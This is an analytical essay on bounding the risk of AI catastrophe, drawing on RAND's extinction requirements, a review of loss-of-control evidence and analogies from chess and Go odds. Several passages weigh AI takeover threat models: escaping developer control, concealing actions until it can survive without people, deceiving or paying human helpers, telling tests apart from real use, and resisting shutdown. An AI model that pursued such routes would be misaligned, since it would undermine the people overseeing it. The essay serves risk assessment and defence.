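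The maximum advantage of nine depends on the values of β. The weakest researcher in Luuk's simulations has β = 0.0009, which raises the maximum to 1,000. The minimum time for a chain of tests is a more reliable limit, but the model assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test. A better scientist might find a test that takes a day, or one that answers several questions at once.

Luuk also finds that slow approvals reduce the advantage of intelligence. In a digital setting, requiring authorisation for some steps cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because both had to wait for approval. People can create this kind of limit on purpose, but it only works if the AI cannot get around the approval step.

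Luuk combines these ideas into a chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe, meaning one that takes from minutes to a couple of weeks. The conditions include quickly gaining any missing knowledge and quickly turning knowledge into control. Luuk shows that the conditions together would be enough for a catastrophe, but an upper bound requires conditions that every catastrophe must meet. He also describes routes that avoid slow experiments, such as using only digital tools or gaining control of dangerous machinery that already exists. An AI that took months or years would not meet his definition of fast, but could still do as much harm.

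A need for human workers can also be a strong limit that later disappears. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research a group could do with unlimited computing power if some tasks still need people:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. The formula applies when σ is below 1. For example, if σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks allows at most 4 times the research that people could do alone. Automating 90% of tasks raises the limit to 100 times, and automating 99% raises it to 10,000 times. The limit disappears once AI can do every task, so anyone relying on the limit has to check how much work still needs people.

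### Does every route need RAND's four requirements?

Besides examining three routes to extinction, the RAND study listed four things an AI would need to cause it. In Scientific American, Vermeer describes them as the goal of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. If every route needs all four, this is an upper-bound argument that also covers the routes RAND did not study.

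The objective is the easiest requirement to do without. The bacteria whose oxygen very likely poisoned much of the life on Earth had no objective. A person could also supply the objective for an obedient AI. Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that machines can pursue goals to different degrees. A thermostat is at one end of the scale, and a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature is at the other. An AI between them might make plans to increase a supermarket chain's profits without taking every opportunity to do so.

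Grace doesn't expect weakly goal-directed systems to search for strange new routes to their goals. This partly supports RAND's requirement, because a plan that must overcome resistance and reach the last survivors probably needs someone or something to pursue it persistently. The requirement is much less convincing for harm that occurs as a side effect, or for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

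Every route needs some physical effect, since people die of physical causes, but the AI need not control the machinery directly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a model without tools can still have a large influence if people or other software act on what it writes. If such influence counts as control, then every route requires control, but that requirement is much easier to meet. Other broad requirements have the same problem. For example, every plan requires that people fail to stop it in time, but estimating the chance of that is almost as hard as estimating the chance that the plan works.

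RAND combines human help and concealment in one requirement, but an AI might need one without the other. It could pay people for ordinary work without persuading them to support its goal, and with enough robots it might not need people at all. It might not have to hide either. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that could legally and physically shut down an AI but would lose a great deal by doing so because they depend on it. An AI would still need to hide if its owners would switch it off once they saw what it was doing.

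An AI that wants to keep running has a strong reason to wait until it can survive without people. But this only limits what it would choose to do, and a reckless AI might not care whether it survives. RAND argues that extinction would require further action after society began to collapse. Yet in RAND's scenario with potent greenhouse gases, the gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the warming could continue after the AI had stopped working. An AI could also cause mass death without surviving the disaster, and people could lose control of an AI while still running the power stations.

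RAND's list therefore usefully describes one kind of attacker, an AI that sets out to kill everyone and has to act against resistance. Its limits don't apply to every route to extinction, and they apply even less to routes to the lesser harms.

### The pathway-and-barrier method

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a more systematic way to look for requirements. In their pathway-and-barrier method, an assessor divides a possible route to disaster into steps and asks what could stop each one. A route to extinction might begin with a dangerous AI system that causes real harm. The harm would then have to spread, people would have to fail to contain it, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. They require separate evidence for each step, because evidence that a failure can spread through power and communications networks does not show that humanity could never recover.

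Different routes to mass harm face different barriers. Training an AI to follow its developers' intentions may stop it from rebelling, but won't stop an authorised user who wants to cause harm. Testing may reveal a dangerous ability and still change nothing if the company releases the AI anyway. A gradual loss of human influence may never include a disaster that emergency services could respond to.

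Sienicki and Sienicki reject assessing every route to harm with a single formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access. Such a formula would put the danger at zero whenever autonomy is zero, although a person could still do great harm with an AI that never acts on its own. They also warn against treating barriers as independent. If two safety checks rely on the same AI model, one flaw may defeat both.

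Their method also shows what an assessment leaves out. They divide the chance of a permanent loss, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and, if it happens, a 10% chance that it leads to a permanent loss. The chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then 1%. If there is also a 2% chance that people permanently lose control without a catastrophe, the total chance of a permanent loss is 3%, and an assessor who studied only catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it.

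A barrier that every known pathway must pass is a good candidate for a requirement common to all plans. But this comparison covers only the pathways that someone has mapped. To extend the requirement to the rest, the assessor needs a reason why no pathway could avoid it. For example, we know that every domino placed on a chessboard covers one square of each colour, because adjacent squares always have different colours.

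### Ten routes with one common requirement

A shared requirement can greatly change the estimate of the total danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten routes all require the AI to escape its developer's control, which it has a 30% chance of doing. Each route also has its own step with a 50% chance of working, and all these chances are independent.

The chance that at least one of the ten separate steps works is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. But none of them matters unless the AI first gets out, so the chance that at least one route works is

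0.3 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.2997

or just under 30%. Someone who overlooked the shared requirement might calculate that each route has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance and then treat the ten routes as independent. That gives 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The mistake is to give the AI ten separate chances to get out when it has only one.

Adding more routes makes the mistake worse. With 100 routes, the faulty calculation gives almost 100%, while the true figure is still no more than 30%. This limit holds whether or not the separate steps are independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, the total would fall to 15%.

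Now add an eleventh route that nobody has described. It does not require the AI to get out of its developer's control, perhaps because the developer carries out the harmful step on the AI's advice. If this route has an independent 20% chance of working, the total becomes

1 − (1 − 0.2997) × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.44

The supposed maximum of 30% was wrong, even though the arithmetic for the ten named routes was right. A correct upper bound has to add the chance of success by a route that avoids the requirement:

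P(some plan works) ≤ P(requirement met) + P(a plan that avoids the requirement works)

The extra term also affects which safety work is most useful. Suppose better security cuts the AI's chance of getting out from 30% to 3%. The total for the ten named routes falls to about 3%, but with the eleventh route it is still about 22%. The security is worth having because it halves the total for all eleven routes, but improving it further would achieve little. People would do better to look for routes that avoid it.

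### Checking requirements against present systems

Researchers can test whether today's AI has the abilities a requirement calls for. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in October, looking at eight properties that published accounts treat as necessary for people to lose control of AI.

Three authors independently scored each study for each property it covered. They asked whether the study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. On each question, they rated the study as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. One insufficient score made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, they counted the evidence as weak if it mostly needed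 caution and strong if it was mostly reasonable, either for or against the property. They then combined the studies into one rating per property and checked how stricter or more lenient scoring would change it.

| Property | Studies | Rating | With stricter scoring | With more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
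| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training scores it | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
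| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception: misleading others to achieve a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely". Autonomous replication is rated speculative because the two studies of it point in opposite directions. Strategic deception has the broadest evidence, but in most of the studies researchers prompted the AI to deceive or strongly guided it towards deception. Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies, which probably favours striking results, and still found no strong evidence for any property.

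The eight properties only partly match RAND's requirements. Persuasion and strategic deception are relevant to getting human help and hiding. Goal misgeneralisation is relevant to how an AI might come to have a harmful objective. Autonomous replication would help an AI survive a shutdown, but its copies would still need electricity and working computers. None of the eight directly measures control of physical systems. The review also leaves out cases in which people gradually hand over control, so it cannot show that every route to loss of control needs these properties.

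Even a reliable finding that AI lacks a necessary property would apply only to the systems researchers had tested. The review covers AI available up to mid-2025, about a year before OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked other companies. Uuk and colleagues therefore call their results "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". They also doubt that researchers could responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions, because a realistic test of whether an AI can escape human control might let it escape.

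## Measuring how far skill makes up for fewer resources

In a conflict with a superhuman AI, people would probably start with far more resources, including the power stations and the armies. We can use chess to measure how much skill it takes to make up for such a lead, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing, which is called giving odds.

The blogger titotal, who also examined the nanotechnology example, tried it in 2023 and reported the results in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. An online conversion put titotal's rating at about 1100, the level of a casual player. The opponent, Stockfish 14, was rated about 3549, which would give titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. Beginners learn to value a pawn at one point, a knight or bishop at three, a rook at five and a queen at nine, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

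| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points at the start | titotal's wins | Games described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 39 to 36 | None | A few |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | About 2% | About 50 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | About half | 4 |
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 90% | 10 |

With an extra queen, titotal simply avoided big mistakes and traded pieces at every opportunity. A lead of 39 points of material to 30 is 30%, but once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

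The extra rook helped titotal much less against Stockfish than two extra bishops did, although it is worth only one point less. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late. Until then, titotal was in effect playing with equal forces, and usually lost most of the lead before the rook came into use. Resources that take a long time to bring into use may help little against a skilled opponent.

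The value of a handicap also depends on who gets it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player at international master level but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. So people's lead in resources would help them less if they used it badly.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, titotal replied, if the amateur has an extra queen. titotal concluded that the victory of brains over brawn is not obvious, and that some imbalances are too large for any intelligence to overcome. A weaker AI that cooperates with people might even defeat a stronger one that doesn't.

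### An engine that expects mistakes

Critics objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent for this test. It chooses its moves as if the other side will always find the best reply. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect play, and it does not favor the lines in which a casual player would go wrong. Its developers had also tuned it for games that start with all the pieces. Some critics predicted that an engine trained to exploit human weaknesses would do far better. They pointed out that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had deliberately given away his queen early in online games and still climbed to a rating of 2500 on Chess.com.

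To help the free chess engine Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, play with missing pieces, its volunteers began with a setting named "contempt", which makes the engine expect weaker replies. This was not enough by itself. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the quality of play fell quickly as they removed more pieces, and the ordinary networks sometimes played as though missing bishops were still on the board. The volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that these were much stronger.

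One of these Leela networks played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial online match, starting each game without one of its knights. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, scoring 83% of the points. According to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), the best earlier result at this speed came from the engine Komodo Dragon, which scored 33% in three matches against grandmasters, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

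*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that Leela played better at odds as it examined more positions, but only up to about 800 positions when it started without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond those limits, its play began to resemble that of the best ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds. A new search method largely avoided the problem and added 150 rating points against humans online.

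Leela's progress in odds games therefore came mainly from a better model of its opponents and of the unusual starting positions. This matters for the "skills" entry in an adversary model because an AI that is brilliant at mathematics but expects people to act perfectly might waste much of its advantage, while one that understands people's mistakes could do more with fewer resources.

### Checking the score from Jerusalem

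On November 29, 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the chess program Leela over the internet. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and played up to 12 opponents at once on a single home computer. Wins and draws earned players prize money, and the setting made cheating difficult. In the 31 games that Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, slightly above the 2300 that FIDE requires for the title of FIDE master.

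Anyone can check that figure with the standard formula for chess ratings, called the Elo formula, which gives a player who is d points stronger odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. If that player's average score is s, counting a win as one point and a draw as half, those odds equal s / (1 − s), so the rating gap is

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Leela scored 18 + 8/2 = 22 points out of 31, so s is about 0.71 and s/(1 − s) is 22/9. The gap is 400 × log₁₀(22/9), or about 155 points. Adding this to 2166 gives about 2321.

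The arithmetic is right, but 31 games is a small sample. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2220 to 2460. Leela performed at 2417 in its 17 games against titled players, and the published figures imply only about 2200 in the other 14. Draws probably don't explain the difference. The Leela Chess Zero project suggests that weaker players more often accept a draw by repeating moves while stronger ones play on, but in this match the titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others drew 3 of 14. The weaker players may instead have been better than their ratings. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their improvement.

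Leela usually won through complicated tactics that a master could have spotted with enough time. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, rates the accuracy of each player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's moves. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%, while some players lost with 90–92%. In the five games that humans won, they simplified the position into a winning endgame.

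### Less time and larger handicaps

Chess ratings from different sources are not interchangeable. In March 2026, the chess engine Leela gave up its queen in return for an opponent's knight in a series of blitz games, which last a few minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) puts its performance at 2614 based on its opponents' FIDE ratings for slow games, 2582 based on their FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. Anyone who compared the Chess.com figure with a FIDE rating would overestimate Leela by more than 400 points.

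The table gives Leela's share of the points in matches with different handicaps. The times are minutes for the whole game plus seconds for each move.

| Leela gives up | Time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Slow game | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 3.5 of 8 (44%) |
| Knight | 3 + 2 | Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, January 2025 | 8.5 of 9 (94%) |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
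| Rook | Mostly 3 + 2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, since February 2025 | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | 90 + 30 | Jerusalem players, November 2025 | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Queen | 1 + 0 | Players above 3000 on Lichess's scale for one-minute games, to January 2025 | 363 of 446 (81%) |
| Queen for a knight | 3 + 1 | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Kaufman, who helps run the odds project, reported the first two results and the one-minute games in the online discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Benjamin, who is rated much lower than Caruana, won a slow match in the same month that Caruana lost almost every blitz game at the same handicap. Leela's performance rating without a rook was 2909 against the top grandmasters at blitz and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, a difference of nearly 600 points on the FIDE scale. Leela moved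 quickly in both, so almost all the extra time went to the humans.

Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that in the spring of 2025, a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2767 to break even at 3 + 2 against Leela playing without its queen, or 2607 if the human moved first. Another estimate in the same discussion puts the break-even level for blitz at about 2350 on the FIDE scale. titotal, rated 1100, had beaten Stockfish nine times out of ten at the same handicap. The pressure of blitz may explain some of this gap. But even if longer games lowered Leela's strength by 600 points, the break-even level would still be about 1750, so titotal's experiment greatly understated what a skilled player can do without a queen.

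Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, argues in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that the fast games prove nothing because it is "way too easy to make dumb errors" at such speeds. Kaufman answers that a strong grandmaster at 3 + 1 plays about as well as an ordinary 2200 player with half an hour, and that longer games for money make cheating harder to detect. Whittington is right that blitz games are weak evidence about people who have time to think, and Kaufman himself expects Leela's ratings to fall by several hundred points in long games. But some real emergencies also leave people little time to think, and the fast games are useful evidence about those. The Jerusalem match is better evidence about other emergencies.

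Leela still loses when its handicap is large enough. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games of queen for knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, who lost on his first day, came back and won. Xiong said practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped. The games Leela lost lasted more than 70 moves on average, because Leela steered toward blocked positions where its opponents struggled to use their extra material.

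Nobody knows how large a handicap the best possible engine could overcome. In October 2025 Uri Blass, who later helped organise the Jerusalem match, guessed that the limit against top players in slow games was somewhere between two pawns and a knight. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, Blass contrasts this with the view of Kaufman and others on the Leela team, who expect that Leela will one day beat top players after starting without a rook. The Jerusalem match doesn't settle the dispute, because the players there were rated hundreds of points below the world's best. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that in slow games Leela would be an even match for a 2400-rated player if it started without a rook, and for a 2600-rated player if it started without a knight.

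### Keeping pieces on the board

titotal tried to trade pieces, and Leela's developers want it to avoid trades for the same reason. Kaufman explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The difference is one unit in both cases, but it is 12.5% of the weaker side's forces in the first and 25% in the second. Every trade also removes options, and a player who relies on complications needs options.

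People facing a superhuman AI would do the equivalent of trading pieces in chess by making the contest simpler. An AI that can only submit a computer program for inspection has fewer ways to surprise anyone than one that negotiates with suppliers and hires staff. But simplifying also limits the AI's usefulness, because useful work often requires the same freedom that makes an AI hard to control.

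Stockfish is weak in positions where no piece can move usefully. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows one in which White has extra pieces but no way through the locked pawns. A beginner can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress.

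Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur rated 2082 on Lichess, tried to use a similar weakness against Leela when it played without a rook. In the games he posted in response to Kaufman, he blocked the centre with pawns and then moved his king back and forth to try to get a draw. He drew 5 of 14 blitz games this way and lost 9. The draws are relevant because a defender may only need to avoid losing. Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, had scored only two points more in the same number of games.

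### Weak Go programs that beat a strong one

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save.

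People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The program was more skilled on average but still lost to a weaker player, and a superhuman AI might likewise have weaknesses that much less capable opponents could exploit.

The weakness proved hard to remove. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions that showed the trick, another alternated between finding new attacks and training against them, and a third used a different kind of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

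People would have to find such a weakness before they could rely on it. Wang and Gleave's attacker could keep practising against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. AI developers have a similar advantage while they can test copies of their own systems as often as they like. They would lose this advantage if the AI could distinguish tests from real use, or if it changed after they had tested it.

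The same result is also bad for defenders, because an AI that guards a computer network could be superhuman in most situations and still have a flaw that a weaker attacker finds by trial and error. An attacker that obtains a copy of the guard can practise against it in private. Practising against a government or an army would be harder, because the attacker cannot copy one and restart it after each failed attempt.

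### What the board leaves out

Both chess players see every piece, but in a real conflict an AI might prepare unnoticed, and people might hide a monitor or a spare means of shutting it down. titotal thinks secret information favours the more intelligent side. It often would, because that side can infer more from the same clues, but it can't infer a secret that left no clues. Hidden facts and bad luck also make a single contest harder to predict than an average over many games. Even in Jerusalem, where Leela scored 71%, it failed to win 13 of its 31 games.

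The rules of chess stop players from interfering with each other away from the board. They don't prevent computer failures. Leela drew a game at two-knight odds in Jerusalem because its computer crashed. Kaufman mentioned in the discussion of Benjamin's match that Leela forfeited another game in January 2025 when a Windows update restarted the machine. An engine can be far better than any human at chess and still be unable to keep its own computer running. Outside chess, people who control an AI's electricity can cut its power, but the AI can also do things a chess engine can't, such as persuade someone to leave the power on.

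Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides. Much of humanity's advantage over an AI consists of people, and the AI could pay or deceive some of them, so counting soldiers or factories may overstate what its opponents can use. The AI's human helpers could also change their minds or report it, which matters more when a plan needs more people.

Chess players start with all the pieces they will ever have, except for promoted pawns, but an AI could add to its resources before anyone knew there was a contest, as the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario do. One of titotal's readers argues that a superintelligence would therefore never reveal itself until it had guaranteed victory. This is the most serious objection to applying the chess results, because the AI could choose when to start. But the objection assumes that the AI can grow unnoticed and has time to wait. Developers might replace it with a newer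 model or catch it by accident, and then it would have to fight with whatever resources it had.

Chess also makes players take turns, so Leela gets no extra moves by deciding faster than its opponent. Outside chess, an AI that worked faster than people could take many actions before they responded, at least where it did not have to wait for experiments or materials.

Leela's odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, so its developers can estimate what a knight or a rook is worth. They now value a rook at about four pawns at the start of a game, rather than the traditional five. Nobody has comparable records of conflicts between people and AI systems with different amounts of money, access or warning time. An assessor therefore cannot use the chess results to judge whether 30 days without detection would be a small advantage or a large one.

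## How much a failed search for plans shows

An assessor may have neither a workable plan nor a limit that rules out every plan, but know that others have searched for a plan and failed, as RAND's researchers did for three routes to extinction. A failed search is some evidence that no workable plan exists. The assessor can work out how strong that evidence is with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

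Let p be the probability, before the search, that a workable plan exists. Let q be the search coverage, the chance that the searchers would have found a workable plan if there was one. Now imagine 100 worlds that look alike to the assessor, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3. A workable plan exists in 50 of them. The searchers find it in 15 of these worlds and miss it in 35. They also find nothing in the 50 worlds where there is nothing to find. If they come back empty-handed, the assessor must be in one of 35 + 50 = 85 worlds, and a workable plan exists in 35 of those, or 41%. In general,

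P(a plan exists, given that the searchers found none) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

With q = 0.9, the searchers would miss the plan in 5 of the 50 worlds where one exists, so the probability that one exists falls to 5/55, or about 9%. The result also depends on the starting probability.

| Before the search | After a search with 30% coverage | After a search with 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
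| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

Two people can therefore agree that a search was excellent and still end up far apart, at 1% and 47%.

The formula assumes that the searchers never mistake a hopeless plan for a workable one. They may also reject a plan that would work, as an 11th-century committee might have rejected the air conditioner, so q has to include the chance that they recognize a workable plan. If they have a 60% chance of thinking of the plan and then a 50% chance of seeing that it works, q is 0.3.

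More searches help if they are independent. Each failed search with 30% coverage multiplies the odds that a plan exists by 0.7, so ten would lower a probability of 50% to about 3%. But ten teams that have read the same reports will tend to overlook the same things. If they would all have found the plan or all have missed it, ten failed searches provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 41%.

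The same rule applies to a failed search for defences. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a reliable defence against a superhuman AI existed, and a 30% chance that researchers would have found it by now if it did. If they have found none, there is still a 41% chance that one exists. Anyone who gives little weight to a failed search for plans because people are not clever enough to find them should give equally little weight to a failed search for defences, unless they can explain why the coverage differs. But a defence only helps if people find it before they need it, perhaps with the help of AI.

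### Estimating the coverage

It is easy to overestimate q. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, ships listened for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. They would probably have heard a working beacon near the plane's last known position, so the silence seemed to be strong evidence that the wreck was not there. In April 2011 another team found the wreck in that area. The beacons had probably failed, so the first search had been much less likely to find the wreck than it seemed.

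One way to measure coverage is to hide known answers and count how many the searchers find. For example, a software company can plant 20 flaws in a program before inspectors examine it. If the inspectors find 12, their coverage is about 60% for flaws of that kind. Similarly, an assessor could describe the situation before a little-known historical event and count how often a team comes up with the strategy that worked. Such tests can only use answers the assessor already has, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

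Another way to estimate how many plans a search misses is to compare two teams. Suppose one team lists 20 workable ways to cause some lesser harm, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 plans, so its coverage is about two-thirds. The second found 10 of the first team's 20, so its coverage is about half. If the teams worked independently, together they missed about 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of all such plans. They found 25 different plans between them, which suggests a total of 30. The true total will be higher if the teams tend to miss the same plans.

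Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a related method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

P(next observation is a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. For example, suppose 20 experts each propose one plan. Seven propose versions of the same idea, five propose a second idea, four propose a third, and the remaining four each propose something unique. The chance that a 21st expert will propose something new is about 4/20, or 20%. If every idea had been proposed at least twice, the estimate would be zero.

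*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to software testing. Testers often use a "fuzzer", which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme treats the program's different behaviours as species and the inputs as an ecologist's sightings. If a million inputs have produced 20 behaviours that occurred only once, the chance that the next input produces a new one is about 1 in 50,000. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has exposed an error, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, because an error would be a new behaviour. That bound applies to a single input, so an attacker who tries millions may still have a good chance of exposing an error.

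The Good–Turing estimate is only valid if the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A 21st expert probably thinks much like the first 20, but a superhuman AI may not. A birdwatcher who only visits a wood by day will eventually stop seeing new species but will still have missed the owls. In the same way, experts could repeat one another's ideas until the estimate fell to zero, without having considered the kinds of plan an AI would. A low estimate shows that new ideas have become rare among the plans people propose, but not whether a workable plan is among the ideas people hardly ever have.

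### The theories that scientists did not think of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have often missed ideas in this way. They commonly support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which only works if they have considered the true theory. Darwin, for instance, proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford finds the same pattern in other theories of heredity and concludes that today's scientists are probably also overlooking serious alternatives to their most fundamental theories.

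Ludwig Fahrbach, another philosopher, replies that science has grown so fast that most of it is recent, and that the best current theories have survived far more work than Darwin's theory of heredity did. On his view, q has risen, and failures from the 19th century may be weak evidence about a search today.

Stanford's argument is a reason to choose a lower q, but not a higher p. Someone who thought, before any search, that there was a 1% chance a workable plan existed could accept the whole argument and still end up slightly below 1%. The argument is a bigger problem for someone who started at 50% and became confident that no plan exists only because experts had found none.

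### What AI found where people had already looked

Recent mathematics offers a better test of coverage. Almost every well-posed problem has an answer, so when mathematicians fail to find one, they have nearly always missed something. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. These were among the problems people had thought about most, so years of effort by able people do not guarantee high coverage.

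AI's coverage can also be low. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and, on October 6, published results on 372 of them, including complete solutions to 63% of the 372 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). So the model completely solved roughly 6% of the problems, using an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per result. If an AI searched for a plan with 6% coverage and found nothing, a 50% probability that one exists would fall only to about 48%. The 6% depends heavily on which problems OpenAI picked. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI did not explain how it selected them.

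AI does not succeed only by stumbling on counterexamples, which made up just 21% of the October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples were a slightly smaller share of AI's results than of human results over the past decade.

### Could people have found the same arguments?

A better-organised search might have high coverage if people could have found these arguments with a little more effort, but no human search would if the arguments were beyond them. Experts have discussed this most fully for the unit distance problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong by constructing sets of points with more such pairs than he thought possible.

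Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof and their separate reactions to it. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. But Thomas Bloom points out that to find this argument, a good mathematician had to meet four conditions at once:

- spend a lot of time on the problem
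- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it
- think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's original construction to other number systems
- know enough of a distant branch of number theory to see that existing results would complete the argument.

A hypothetical example shows how such conditions can make even a large search fail. Suppose each condition holds for one mathematician in ten, independently of the others. Then only one in 10,000 meets all four, and the chance that a field of 1,000 includes such a person is less than 10%. Adding more mathematicians of the same kind would raise that chance slowly, whereas persuading all 1,000 to try to disprove the conjecture would raise it to about 63%.

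Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who commented on the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they did studying the AI's solution. But nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. Timothy Gowers suspects that a few short hints, beginning with "Look for a counterexample", would have taken an expert most of the way to finding one. He had thought about the problem himself and never considered disproving the conjecture.

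Jacob Tsimerman is more cautious, because he looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of the kind of construction that eventually worked, but found it "very scary" and did not pursue it. Will Sawin explains that giving up was reasonable because the most natural way to extend Erdős's construction produces the same result in every number system. Someone who tried it would see no sign of getting closer. Tsimerman also warns that proofs always look obvious once they are finished. That warning applies to Wood's estimate, which she made after seeing the solution.

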